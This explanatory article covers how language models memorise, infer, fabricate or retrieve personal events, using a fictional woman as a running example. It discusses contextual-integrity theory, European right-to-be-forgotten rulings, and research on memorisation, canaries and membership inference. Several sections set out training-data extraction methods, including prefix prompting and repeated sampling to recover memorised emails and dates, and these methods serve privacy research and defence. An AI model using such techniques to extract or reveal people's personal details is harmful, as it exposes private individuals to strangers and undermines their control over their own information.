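# Privacy risks when language models recall or reveal personal and historical events

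## What a language model can know about a person's past

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers build the models from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. This writing records events in real people's lives, such as births, illnesses, court cases and changes of address, and chatbots sometimes mention these events to strangers. Personal event information means any statement that something happened to an identifiable person, or that the person did something, with or without a date.

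Maren Oskarby, a fictional woman, was born on 3 April 1978, and her choir lists her date of birth on its website. On 12 June 2009 her local paper, the Ellerwick Courier, reported that magistrates had fined her, "aged 31", for drink-driving. In 2014 she spent three weeks in hospital with severe depression. She told her family and a few friends, one of whom described the stay in a public blog post and took it down a year later. Text about each of these three events has therefore been publicly available online at some point.

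### How a model learns from text

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in the first tokens of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose the choir's page reads "Maren Oskarby, born 3 April 1978", and the model has reached "April". If it gives "1978" a probability of 1 per cent, the penalty is about 4.6; at 50 per cent it is about 0.7. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process for each token in the collection.

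The parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn an input into these probabilities. The largest model with openly available parameters in July 2026 had 2.8 trillion of them. Whatever the model learned about Oskarby in training is stored in parameters that it also uses for grammar and geography, so there is no separate entry on her to look up or delete. Much of what a model learns is general, for instance that court reports tend to give the defendant's age. Memorisation is the storage of details specific to particular training texts, such as the fact that this defendant was 31.

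Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to continue text of every sort. If asked a question at this point, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions occur on the web. Fine-tuning uses far less text, typically examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's own attempts, to produce an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Oskarby's events would normally enter the model in pretraining, along with the Courier's archive, but personal details can also enter in fine-tuning if a company uses its own emails or customer chats. A chatbot fine-tuned to refuse questions about private people may still have the answers stored in its parameters.

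### Five routes to the same sentence

If a model has memorised the Courier's report verbatim, someone who types its opening words can get the rest of the paragraph exactly as the newspaper printed it, including the street name.

In association recall, the model has learned a link between a name and a fact, and it can state the fact in wording that appears nowhere in its training text. For example, a user asks when Oskarby's birthday is, and the chatbot gives the day and month in a sentence of its own.

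A chatbot can also work out an event that no text states. The Courier gave Oskarby's age as 31 on 12 June 2009, which places her birth between 13 June 1977 and 12 June 1978. A choir programme thanks her for singing "on her birthday, 3 April", so she was born on 3 April 1978. Such inferences are one reason to suspect that models with a better grasp of dates and sequences will expose more of what people want kept private. The privacy theorist Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison that shows how little information an inference can require. A priest mentions at a party that the first person ever to confess to him owned up to a murder. Later a guest greets the priest warmly and remarks that he was the priest's first confessor. Only someone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest confessed to murder.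 A model can also combine a single remark with general patterns. For example, it might guess that someone has depression from a friend's post about "three weeks on the ward" and the name of the clinic.

Language models fabricate because they are trained to produce likely text, whether or not it is true. A chatbot asked about Oskarby's criminal record may add a 2011 fraud conviction that never happened, in the same tone as the real fine. Fabricated details can also be correct by chance. Someone who knows a person's birth year and guesses the day and month will be right about once in 365 tries.

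In retrieval, the chatbot takes the information from a web search, an uploaded document or a saved conversation while it is answering. It can find and summarise the Courier's page even if its parameters contain nothing about Oskarby.

Suppose a chatbot states that Oskarby was in hospital in 2014. The model may have reproduced a line of the deleted blog post, recalled a link between her name and the clinic, inferred the stay from a missed choir season, or made up a claim that happened to be true. Or the chatbot may have just found a copy of the post. The user would see the same sentence in each case. A run of fifty words identical to the Courier's is very unlikely to be chance, but a date is only a few tokens long, so a match is weaker evidence. The question may also supply a cue. For example, a user who asks how Oskarby coped "after the clinic" has already provided most of the answer. Asking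 the chatbot where it got the information doesn't help much, because the model generates that explanation by the same process as the first answer. A link to a web page is better evidence of retrieval, but the model's parameters may have held the fact as well.

How a model arrives at a claim about Oskarby may matter little to her, since an employer can reject her over a false conviction as easily as over a true one. It does affect which protections work. Taking down the Courier's page stops retrieval from that page but doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Removing the hospital stay from training text prevents a model from memorising it, though the model may still infer it from the remaining text.

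### Why a published event can still be private

The theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. It is the best-known answer to a common argument against complaints like Oskarby's, that once the Courier has printed a report, nobody can object when a chatbot repeats it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) developed the theory from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice". People share information within particular social settings, such as health care, a courtroom or a friendship, and each setting has norms about who may pass on what. On this account, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because that is how information should move in medicine.

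To judge a flow, Nissenbaum asks for five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes (in confidence, with consent, by court order and so on). If one of them changes, a flow that was appropriate may stop being so. Applied to Oskarby, the comparison looks like this:

| Parameter | The hospital writes to her doctor, 2014 | The Courier prints its report, 2009 | A chatbot answers a stranger, 2026 |
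|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Oskarby as patient | Oskarby as defendant | Oskarby as a name in a question |
| Sender | Ward physician | Local newspaper | Company that runs the chatbot |
| Recipient | Her family doctor | Readers in and around Ellerwick | Anyone who types her name |
| Information type | Diagnosis and dates | Offence and fine | Either, or both together |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Open justice, as current news | On request, no reason needed |

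Nissenbaum makes the same comparison for court records that move from paper files in a courthouse to the web. The five parameters show that the move affects privacy even though the documents are identical. Its defenders overlook this when they conclude that no one's privacy has changed.

A mismatch with existing norms counts only as a provisional violation. The theory then requires weighing the interests of everyone affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning can count against an individual's privacy, as when doctors report an infectious disease to the authorities. Nissenbaum concedes that a presumption in favour of established norms may look naive, since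 powerful people often set those norms. Chatbots pose a further difficulty because hardly any settled norms exist for them yet. The theory can identify what changed between the Courier's page and the chatbot's answer, but people can still disagree about how much the change matters.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, applied this view of privacy to language models and asked what a developer would have to remove from the training text to respect it. They found this difficult to determine because secrets in ordinary prose have no clear boundaries. For example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's reply still reveals the divorce because he asks about custody of the children. If the developer then deletes the whole conversation, a separate message remains in which Bob tells Charlie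 the news. A filter for card or telephone numbers would catch none of these messages. Oskarby's hospital stay is a similar secret, since a friend wrote the text that exposed it and she published nothing herself.

A secret can be repeated many times without becoming public. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, among themselves for over a year before publication, and the subject stayed confidential. It then became front-page news, but the identity of the sources had to remain hidden more or less forever. Whether a fact is private can therefore change after a developer has collected the text, and it can change differently for two facts in the same email. As a result, a dataset cleaned by one year's standards can be out of date in another year.

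Brown and colleagues also distinguish publicly accessible text from text that its writers intended for the public. One early experiment extracted a software developer's name, address and telephone number from a language model. The developer had posted them as contact details on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they were appropriate. People also delete and correct what they put online, but a model trained on the earlier version can still contain it. If a model's training text was collected in 2014, the friend's blog post may remain in the model long after its author came to regret it.

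The paper's remedy is to train only on text that people explicitly meant for full public use, now and in the future. This would exclude the blog post under any interpretation that gives Oskarby a say. Whether it would exclude the Courier's report is much less clear, because the newspaper certainly meant its court page for the public, but the woman in it had no choice. The paper's claim that language models don't understand context well enough to sort such cases is dated, because models have improved so much since 2022. Its point that the facts needed to judge whether a disclosure is appropriate are often not in the text, where a person or a model could find them, has held up better.

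### When an old public fact becomes private again

European courts have had to decide how to treat reports like the Courier's as they age. The leading case began with two announcements in the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia in 1998. They advertised an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, a lawyer with social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The Spanish data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered the publication, but upheld his complaint against Google.

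In its *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014), usually called Google Spain, the Court of Justice of the European Union held a search engine responsible for its own processing of personal data that appear on other people's pages. *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* (Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) treats as central the court's reasoning that even lawful processing of accurate data can become unlawful over time, once the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose. A person may then have a right to break the link between their name and the page, without having to prove harm. This right gives way where the public has a strong interest in the information, for instance because of the person's role in public life. The page itself stays up, and searches on other terms still find it. The court was also concerned that search engines provide a "structured overview" of someone's life, assembled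 from items that a searcher could otherwise have connected only with great difficulty.

Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius object that the judgment never expressly mentions freedom of expression, although delisting affects the publisher, the reader and arguably the search engine. The judges held that privacy overrides the public's interest "as a rule", whereas the European Court of Human Rights gives the two rights equal respect. A private company also makes the first decision in each case, and it may be poorly placed to do so.

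Nine years later, the European Court of Human Rights extended the idea from search engines to newspaper archives in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). In 1994, the Belgian daily Le Soir had published a short article about several road accidents. It gave the full name of a doctor, identified in the judgment as G., who had caused one of them while under the influence of alcohol, killing two people and injuring three. G. received a suspended prison sentence in 2000 and legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008, Le Soir put its archive online for free, and the article began to appear among the first search results for his name. G. feared losing his job and patients. Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with the letter X in the online version, and the European Court found by twelve votes to five that this did not violate Hurbain's freedom of expression.

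They set out seven criteria for such requests:

- the nature of the information;
- the time since the events and since publication;
- any present interest in the information, including historical or scientific interest;
- whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since;
- the harm that continued availability does;
- how easily people can reach the article;
- the effect on press freedom.

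In G.'s case the judges saw no reason to overturn the Belgian finding that an open archive had given a rehabilitated man a "virtual criminal record". But they kept the ruling narrow, holding that the integrity of press archives remains the guiding principle, that anyone who wants an article altered must give evidence of serious harm, and that the European Convention on Human Rights contains no free-standing right to be forgotten.

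The press saw the decision as a dangerous precedent. The publishers of The Times and The Guardian had intervened alongside press-freedom groups to defend the archives (Tobitt, 2023, *European Court extends ‘right to be forgotten’*). Article 19, one of those groups, responded in *European Court of Human Rights*, which calls interference with archives "akin to rewriting history". The practical argument for protecting archives is that nobody can tell in advance which old reports will matter. An unknown driver may stand for office, or a historian may need a run of minor news items to see how a society treated drink-driving. Newspapers that face such requests may delete articles to avoid lawsuits, or leave names out from the start. The five dissenting judges spoke of a "right to remember". They thought G. had offered no evidence of serious harm and should have gone to the search engines first,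 since these had made the article so easy to find.

The dissenters have a strong argument about the order of remedies, because both Hurbain and the Belgian government agreed that delisting is generally the milder measure. The charge of rewriting history fits this case less well, because the article stayed online with only G.'s name removed, and the printed edition still includes the name. A concurring judge, Frédéric Krenc, asked what G.'s identity still added to a report on road deaths after twenty years, and doubted that people who search an archive by name are usually doing historical research. Krenc also accepted that an old report can become more important with time.

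Oskarby's fine is now seventeen years old, about as old as G.'s article was when he first wrote to Le Soir. She has never held public office, and nobody died. Under the seven criteria, she would have a fair case for replacing her name with an X in the Courier's archive, if she could show serious harm. Her hospital stay also belongs to the intimate sphere that the European Court of Human Rights treats as particularly sensitive. But both courts relied on being able to keep a document while weakening its link to a name. The document and the link are hard to separate in a language model, a problem that data protection authorities have since had to take up. Association recall consists of that link, and a model trained before the Courier removed her name could still supply it.

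## Why models memorise rare facts, and how memorisation is measured

Oskarby's full date of birth appears on a single choir page, among trillions of tokens of other text, but a model may still memorise it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gave the first theoretical account of why an accurate learner may have to memorise single examples, including ones that look useless. Memorisation has a poor reputation in machine learning because it often accompanies overfitting, where a model matches its training data closely but does badly on new data.

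### Why an accurate learner keeps one-off facts

Feldman set out to explain why the best image and text classifiers memorise labels, which good training should discourage according to standard theory. These classifiers got 95 to 100 per cent of their training labels right, even on tasks where they got only 50 to 80 per cent right on new examples, so they must have memorised the labels of unusual and even mislabelled examples.

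The explanation rests on the "long tail", the pattern in which a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. Suppose a learner reads 50,000 mentions of people, each with a fact attached. The mentions come from a population of 50,000 in which the second most mentioned person comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The learner must later supply the right fact for new mentions drawn in the same way. The argument then runs as follows:

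1. Many people appear only once. In this example, about 17 per cent of the mentions are the only one of that person.
2. Nothing in the other mentions reveals the person's fact, so the learner must either store it or guess.
3. Storing it pays off if the person's true frequency is around 1 in 50,000, because they will probably come up again. If they are far rarer, it is wasted effort.
4. A single mention looks the same in both cases, so a learner can't keep the useful facts without keeping the useless ones too.
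5. People with a frequency of around 1 in 50,000 together account for too many future mentions to ignore.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on forgetting:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of an item that has appeared exactly once. In the example it is about 0.47 in 50,000, five times the frequency of the rarest person. A learner that fails on all the one-off mentions has an error rate at least 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15 per cent if there are ten possible answers.

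The argument applies only in part to facts about private people. Birth dates fit the second step very well, since a model can't infer Oskarby's from other people's. Pretraining also favours getting such dates right, because it penalises a wrong token on a choir's page as heavily as one in an encyclopedia. But a developer who doesn't want a chatbot to tell strangers when someone was born loses nothing of value when it gets the date wrong. Memorising the date is therefore necessary for the training objective but not for a useful product. The theorem also describes a learner close to the best possible, and it doesn't estimate how many one-off facts a real model keeps.

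Feldman's result concerns labels, one per example. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends it to the rest of the example, using tasks that include a simplified form of next-token prediction. It proves that, given *n* examples with *d* bits of detail each, any learner with close to the lowest achievable error must hold information on the order of *n* × *d* bits about those examples, even when most of it is irrelevant to the task. This is because a single example of its kind doesn't show which details will matter next time. The offence, the date or the street name in the Courier's report might help to predict the next text about Oskarby, so the safest course is to keep them all. A learner needs to keep less of this detail when it has more examples of the same kind.

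The proof assumes that different kinds of example are independent, which the paper calls a significant simplification for natural language. It is also about the information a model contains and does not show that anyone could extract it.

The evidence for the theory is stronger for images than for text. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that deleting memorised images from the training set noticeably lowered accuracy. For language models, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained 18 open models on artificial languages with known grammars. The models memorised some strings before they reached their best performance on unseen ones. This supports the theory, though training repeatedly on text from a small grammar is very different from making one pass over the web. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning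 via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the settings in such proofs generalise to typical datasets.

Other theoretical work predicts that models will get many facts of this kind wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave a proof for arbitrary facts, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalised it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is compatible with Feldman, because the birthdays that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical rule, uses the share of observations that occur once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be entirely new. Many birthdays that appear once therefore suggest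 that many others are missing from the training text, and for those the model produces plausible dates. The same model could memorise Oskarby's birthday from one page and invent her neighbour's. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match real frequencies, so it does not cover a chatbot that always answers "I don't know".

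### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement on guessing must come from memorisation. They calculated the amount memorised as the number of bits in the data minus the number still needed to encode it with the trained model's help. As they enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

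Estimates of how much a model can store vary with the set-up. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reported 2 bits per parameter for facts that the model saw 1,000 times each, and 0.7 when each parameter was compressed to four bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-data method with a different family of models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The range of 2 to 4 bits that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes from earlier work therefore does not hold for every set-up.

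Even at the low figure of 0.8 bits per parameter, a model has plenty of room for short facts. A date of birth within a given century is one of 36,525 possibilities, so storing it takes about 15.2 bits. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters could hold the birth dates of everyone alive more than fifteen times over, not counting the space needed to identify each person.

A model can't memorise most of the passages it is trained on. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. An equal share for a 100-token court report would be 0.2 bits, less than the one bit needed to record the answer to a yes-or-no question. However, storage is not divided equally, and repeated text takes up far more than an equal share.

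None of these estimates gives the chance that a model stores a fact that appears only once in its training data. The figure of 2 bits came from facts with 1,000 exposures. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that memorisation of individual passages falls once the dataset outgrows the model's capacity. They suggest that the model then has to save space by learning what many passages have in common. Limited capacity alone doesn't rule out memorisation of a single mention of Oskarby's birthday, but finding out whether it happened requires a measurement.

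### Getting training text back out

The most common measure is extraction by prefix. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, define it for a passage that is already known to be in the training text. The tester gives the model the beginning, often 50 tokens, and the model continues by always choosing the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. The result is yes or no:

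extracted = 1 if the continuation equals the true next 50 tokens, otherwise 0

This measure takes little compute, but some passages are predictable enough for a model to produce them without having seen them. It also misses association recall, so a chatbot that gives Oskarby's birthday in its own words scores zero. The prefix is also a large cue that a stranger who knows only her name would not have.

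A single wrong token also counts as failure. In one case that Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues traced, a version of the open model Pythia got the first 36 tokens right. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked another, and the output never returned to the passage. When the model instead sampled at random from its more probable tokens, as chatbots commonly do, it produced the whole passage 16.2 per cent of the time.

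Probabilistic extraction takes this into account. The probability *p* of the true continuation is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens in turn, and one run of the model is enough to compute it. The chance of seeing the continuation at least once in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, a user needs about 3,000 tries.

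Sampling a model repeatedly can extract much more memorised text than a single attempt. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in Pythia's training text. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them from a version with 2.8 billion parameters, while the upper limit with repeated sampling was 9.04 per cent. To check whether so many tries would produce matches by chance, the team ran the same test on emails that were not in the training text. With 500,000 tries, 4.4 per cent of the training emails had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 0.3 per cent of the other emails.

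Short answers are easier to get right by chance. A random guess among 36,525 possible birth dates is right with probability 0.000027, so a model that gives the right date with probability 0.001 does more than 35 times better than chance. But if the question asks only for the day and month, a random guess is right with probability 0.0027, and the same model does worse than chance. A user who tries 1,000 times also gets many wrong dates and needs some way to recognise the right one. Card and telephone numbers can be checked elsewhere, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues point out, but a hospital stay usually can't.

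Exact matching also misses near-copies, such as a passage with one changed comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, estimate the total probability of all continuations within a small number of token edits of the original. For a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model produced the exact text with probability 0.14, and the exact text or one of two close variants with probability 0.36. A fifty-token passage has more than a trillion variants with up to two substitutions, so the method searches for the most probable ones and reports a lower bound. Including near-verbatim copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from one large open model from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. This tolerance can mislead for personal events, because a version of the Courier's report with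 the wrong year would count as a near-verbatim match even though it states something false about Oskarby.

### Ranking a secret against its alternatives

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the canary, an invented secret that researchers place in training text, and exposure, a measure of how much the model later leaks it. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model too small to store the whole dataset. When they typed the sentence up to "078-", the model supplied the remaining digits.

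To calculate exposure, a tester takes every value that could have stood in the secret's place, sorts them by the probability the model gives them, and notes the rank of the true one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

For a birth date among 36,525 candidates, rank 1 gives the maximum exposure of about 15.2 bits. Rank 1,000 gives 15.2 − 10.0, or about 5.2 bits, which means the correct date is among the model's thousand most likely candidates but isn't its top one. A canary that the model hasn't memorised typically ranks near the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

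Exposure detects memorisation too weak to show in the model's output, so it is useful for testing a product before release. Carlini and colleagues applied it to Smart Compose, a Google tool that completes sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. A canary that occurred once in a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Even one inserted 10,000 times reached only 10 bits, far too little for their methods to extract it. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary inserted four times. Memorisation depends on the amount of other training text and the number of passes through it.

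A secret can rank high among the candidates and still be unlikely to appear in a model's output. In another of their experiments, "The random number is 281265017" ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. Yet the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a casual user would probably never have seen the secret. To measure rank, a tester needs a list of candidates and access to the model's probabilities, which companies that run chatbots may not provide.

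Unlike a random number, a real fact can be partly inferred from other details in the prompt. If the prompt mentions that Oskarby was 31 on 12 June 2009, only 365 birth dates remain possible. A model that can do the subtraction will rank all of them above the rest, which gives her date an exposure of at least 6.6 bits even if the model was never trained on the choir's page. A fair test would compare the result with that of a model given the same cue but not trained on the secret.

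Exposure can also change for reasons unrelated to the secret. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned a small open model on emails containing four-digit codes. The exposure of codes that appeared twice was well above baseline when other codes in the training set appeared up to 64 times, but stayed at baseline when every code appeared twice. A canary's exposure therefore describes one training run, and may not hold for a real person's record in the same text.

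Researchers must insert canaries before training, so the method doesn't work on a model already trained without them. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) instead use random strings already in the training text, such as shortened web addresses and the long codes that software uses to identify files. They generate new strings in the same format and check how the model ranks the real one among them. This works because every string of that format was equally likely to occur, which isn't true of birth dates or illnesses.

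### Testing whether a text was in the training set

Membership inference tests whether the choir's page was in the training text at all. The simplest version computes the model's average penalty on the page and answers yes if it falls below a threshold. Short, plain sentences get low penalties anyway, so stronger tests need a comparison. The best-known, LiRA, trains many additional models, some with the page and some without, and then calculates

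likelihood ratio = probability of the observed penalty if the page was in training ÷ probability of that penalty if it was not

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the example was in the training data. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that reliable estimates typically require dozens of extra models, which takes too much compute when the models are large.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen outside text. Random guessing would get 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. For one small model, training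 with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

Tests that need less compute do worse. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six published methods could distinguish text that Pythia models had already been trained on from text that came later in their training. None did significantly better than chance on any model size.

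Many earlier membership tests seemed to succeed because the training texts and the outside texts came from different periods. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles written from 2023 onwards as outside texts. A simple word-counting program with no access to any language model could separate the two groups by detecting changes in writing over time. It identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Any membership test on news about people risks mistaking a difference in dates for evidence that a text was in the training data.

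Membership is also hard to define in natural text because of paraphrases and near-copies. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a lightly edited version of a training text may preserve the sensitive information without matching the original string. If a model learned about Oskarby's hospital stay from a reworded copy of her friend's post, a correct test would show that the original post was not in the training data.

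A positive result from membership inference doesn't mean that the facts in the text can be recovered. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction. In some of their small models, Morris and colleagues could identify training texts almost perfectly but extract none of them. Membership alone can still reveal private information. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on letters to its patients, evidence that a letter to Oskarby was among them would reveal that she had been a patient there.

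### Comparing models trained with and without a text

Counterfactual memorisation measures the difference that one text makes to the model. Feldman defined it for labels, as the probability of a correct answer after training with the example minus the probability after training without it. Ghosh and colleagues use a version for language models, based on the penalty at the same stage of training:

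counterfactual score = (penalty without the text − penalty with it) ÷ penalty without the text

Suppose that after three passes through the training text, a model trained on the choir's page gives the token "1978" on that page a probability of 50 per cent, for a penalty of 0.69. A model trained without the page gives it 1 per cent, for a penalty of 4.61. The score is (4.61 − 0.69) ÷ 4.61, or 0.85.

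The difference may partly be a matter of timing, because the model without the page might have got there later by other means. Contextual memorisation, which Ghosh and colleagues propose, therefore uses the lowest penalty that this model reaches at any stage:

contextual score = (lowest penalty without the text − penalty with it) ÷ lowest penalty without the text

Suppose the second model eventually learns from court reports how ages and dates relate to each other. The probability that a person aged 31 on 12 June 2009 was born in 1978 is about 45 per cent, so the penalty falls to about 0.8 and the contextual score is only about 0.14. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score.

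Both measures separate memorisation from general skill better than extraction does, but they require retraining the model for each text. Ghosh and colleagues avoid some of this retraining by substituting a similar unseen string, which is easier in an artificial language than on the web. Both measures can also miss memorisation when a text is duplicated. If a second website copies the choir's page, removing either copy alone may change almost nothing, leaving both scores close to zero for a date the model has memorised.

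The choice of measure can reverse the order in which strings appear to be memorised. Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings of different frequency through the same training run. By a fixed penalty threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string first, after six passes, and the rarest last, after twelve. By the counterfactual and contextual measures, the rarest came first. Frequent strings shared so many patterns with the rest of the text that the model could predict them fairly well without having seen them.

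A low contextual score doesn't mean that Oskarby's birth year is safe from disclosure. As a model gets better at working out birth years from ages, its contextual score for "1978" falls, but a stranger who asks for the year is no less likely to get it.

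## Experiments that plant personal details in training text

A model may recall a widely copied sentence because it was repeated in training or because it is easy to predict. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using text already on the web. They can if they write the personal details themselves, randomly choose how many times each one appears in the training text, and test the trained model. Random assignment lets them test whether repetition causes recall, and the details randomly left out of training show how often the model would be right without seeing them.

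### Biographies inserted during pretraining

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in pretraining. They trained eight main models, with about 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, with or without inserted passages. The insertions made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger. They randomly chose whether each passage would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer options for the smaller sets of passages. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions to keep these counts accurate.

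Three kinds of inserted text concern privacy. The first is a set of invented biographies written from a template. Dora Sloan, for instance, comes from Phoenix, Arizona, was born on 15 May 1968 and dives competitively. Each biography also gives a university, an email address and a long identification code. Birthplaces and universities fit the person's nationality, while birth dates, email addresses and codes are random. The second is a set of opening sentences from European Court of Human Rights cases, which describe the real people who brought the cases. The third is a set of chats in which crowdworkers played assigned characters under usernames such as FloodBassoon371.

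The team tested the biographies with cues that ranged from the whole biography minus one detail to only the name. The model either picked the missing detail from a list, usually of ten candidates, or wrote it out. With the fuller cues, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right almost every time about biographies that had appeared 16 times. With only the name, accuracy was much lower. The average insertion was about 98 tokens long, so 16 copies make up roughly 1,600 of the 100 billion training tokens.

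The result for the court cases was similar, but the team could run only one test on them, in which the model continues the text from its beginning. No single question fit every case, because a date in a judgment may be that of a birth or some other event. The court cases contain the only real dated events among the biographies, and the published scores don't separate these events from birth dates.

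Details from the same biography leaked at different rates. Given a name and nationality, the models could pick almost every kind of detail from the list, including the date of birth, if the biography had appeared often enough. The exception was occupation, which they picked correctly less than 50 per cent of the time. The models wrote out email addresses accurately under every cue. They could complete the identification code when given the rest of the biography, but produced a generic sentence when given only the name. A better question might have drawn out the code, so Wei and colleagues treat all their figures as lower bounds. The comparison models are necessary because even models trained without the biographies could often infer nationality from a name.

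A membership test shows the effects of repetition and model size in more detail. The figures below are AUCs for models trained on 500 billion tokens, using each model's average penalty on the invented biographies. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Appearances in training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
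| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same test on the larger model trained without the biographies gave scores between 0.49 and 0.52, as it should.

Oskarby's full date of birth appears on one choir page, so it belongs in the first row, where the test barely beats guessing. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study models throughout training, cites Hubble as evidence that verbatim memorisation takes substantial repetition. It adds that when a model seems to have memorised something after one reading, it has often reconstructed a template or a common pattern. But when Wei and colleagues inserted exam questions with their answers, the models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on three of the question sets after a single exposure.

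Models can also learn personal details from copies that are worded differently. In a further run, another language model reworded each biography as many times as it was due to appear, and software checked that every fact survived. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy with the cue that contained the most information fell from 100 to 89 per cent. Given only the name, however, this model did better on often-repeated biographies than the one trained on exact copies. Rewording therefore seems to weaken verbatim memorisation and strengthen association recall. Several news outlets may report the same arrest in their own words, and a filter that deletes repeated passages would keep all the versions.

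The chats tested inference, because the training text included the conversations but not the character descriptions behind them. The models did little better than chance when choosing which of ten descriptions matched a username. They could sometimes identify an account from a description of its owner, though their best result when choosing among ten usernames was 34 per cent, for chats that had appeared 64 times.

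### How the rest of the corpus changes the risk

When a detail appeared the same number of times, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a protection. They conclude that memorisation depends on how often a detail appears relative to the size of the corpus. If nothing else mattered, 80 copies in the larger corpus would leak as much as 16 in the smaller one. Comparing two corpus sizes is enough to show that leakage falls in the larger corpus, but not that it falls in proportion to corpus size.

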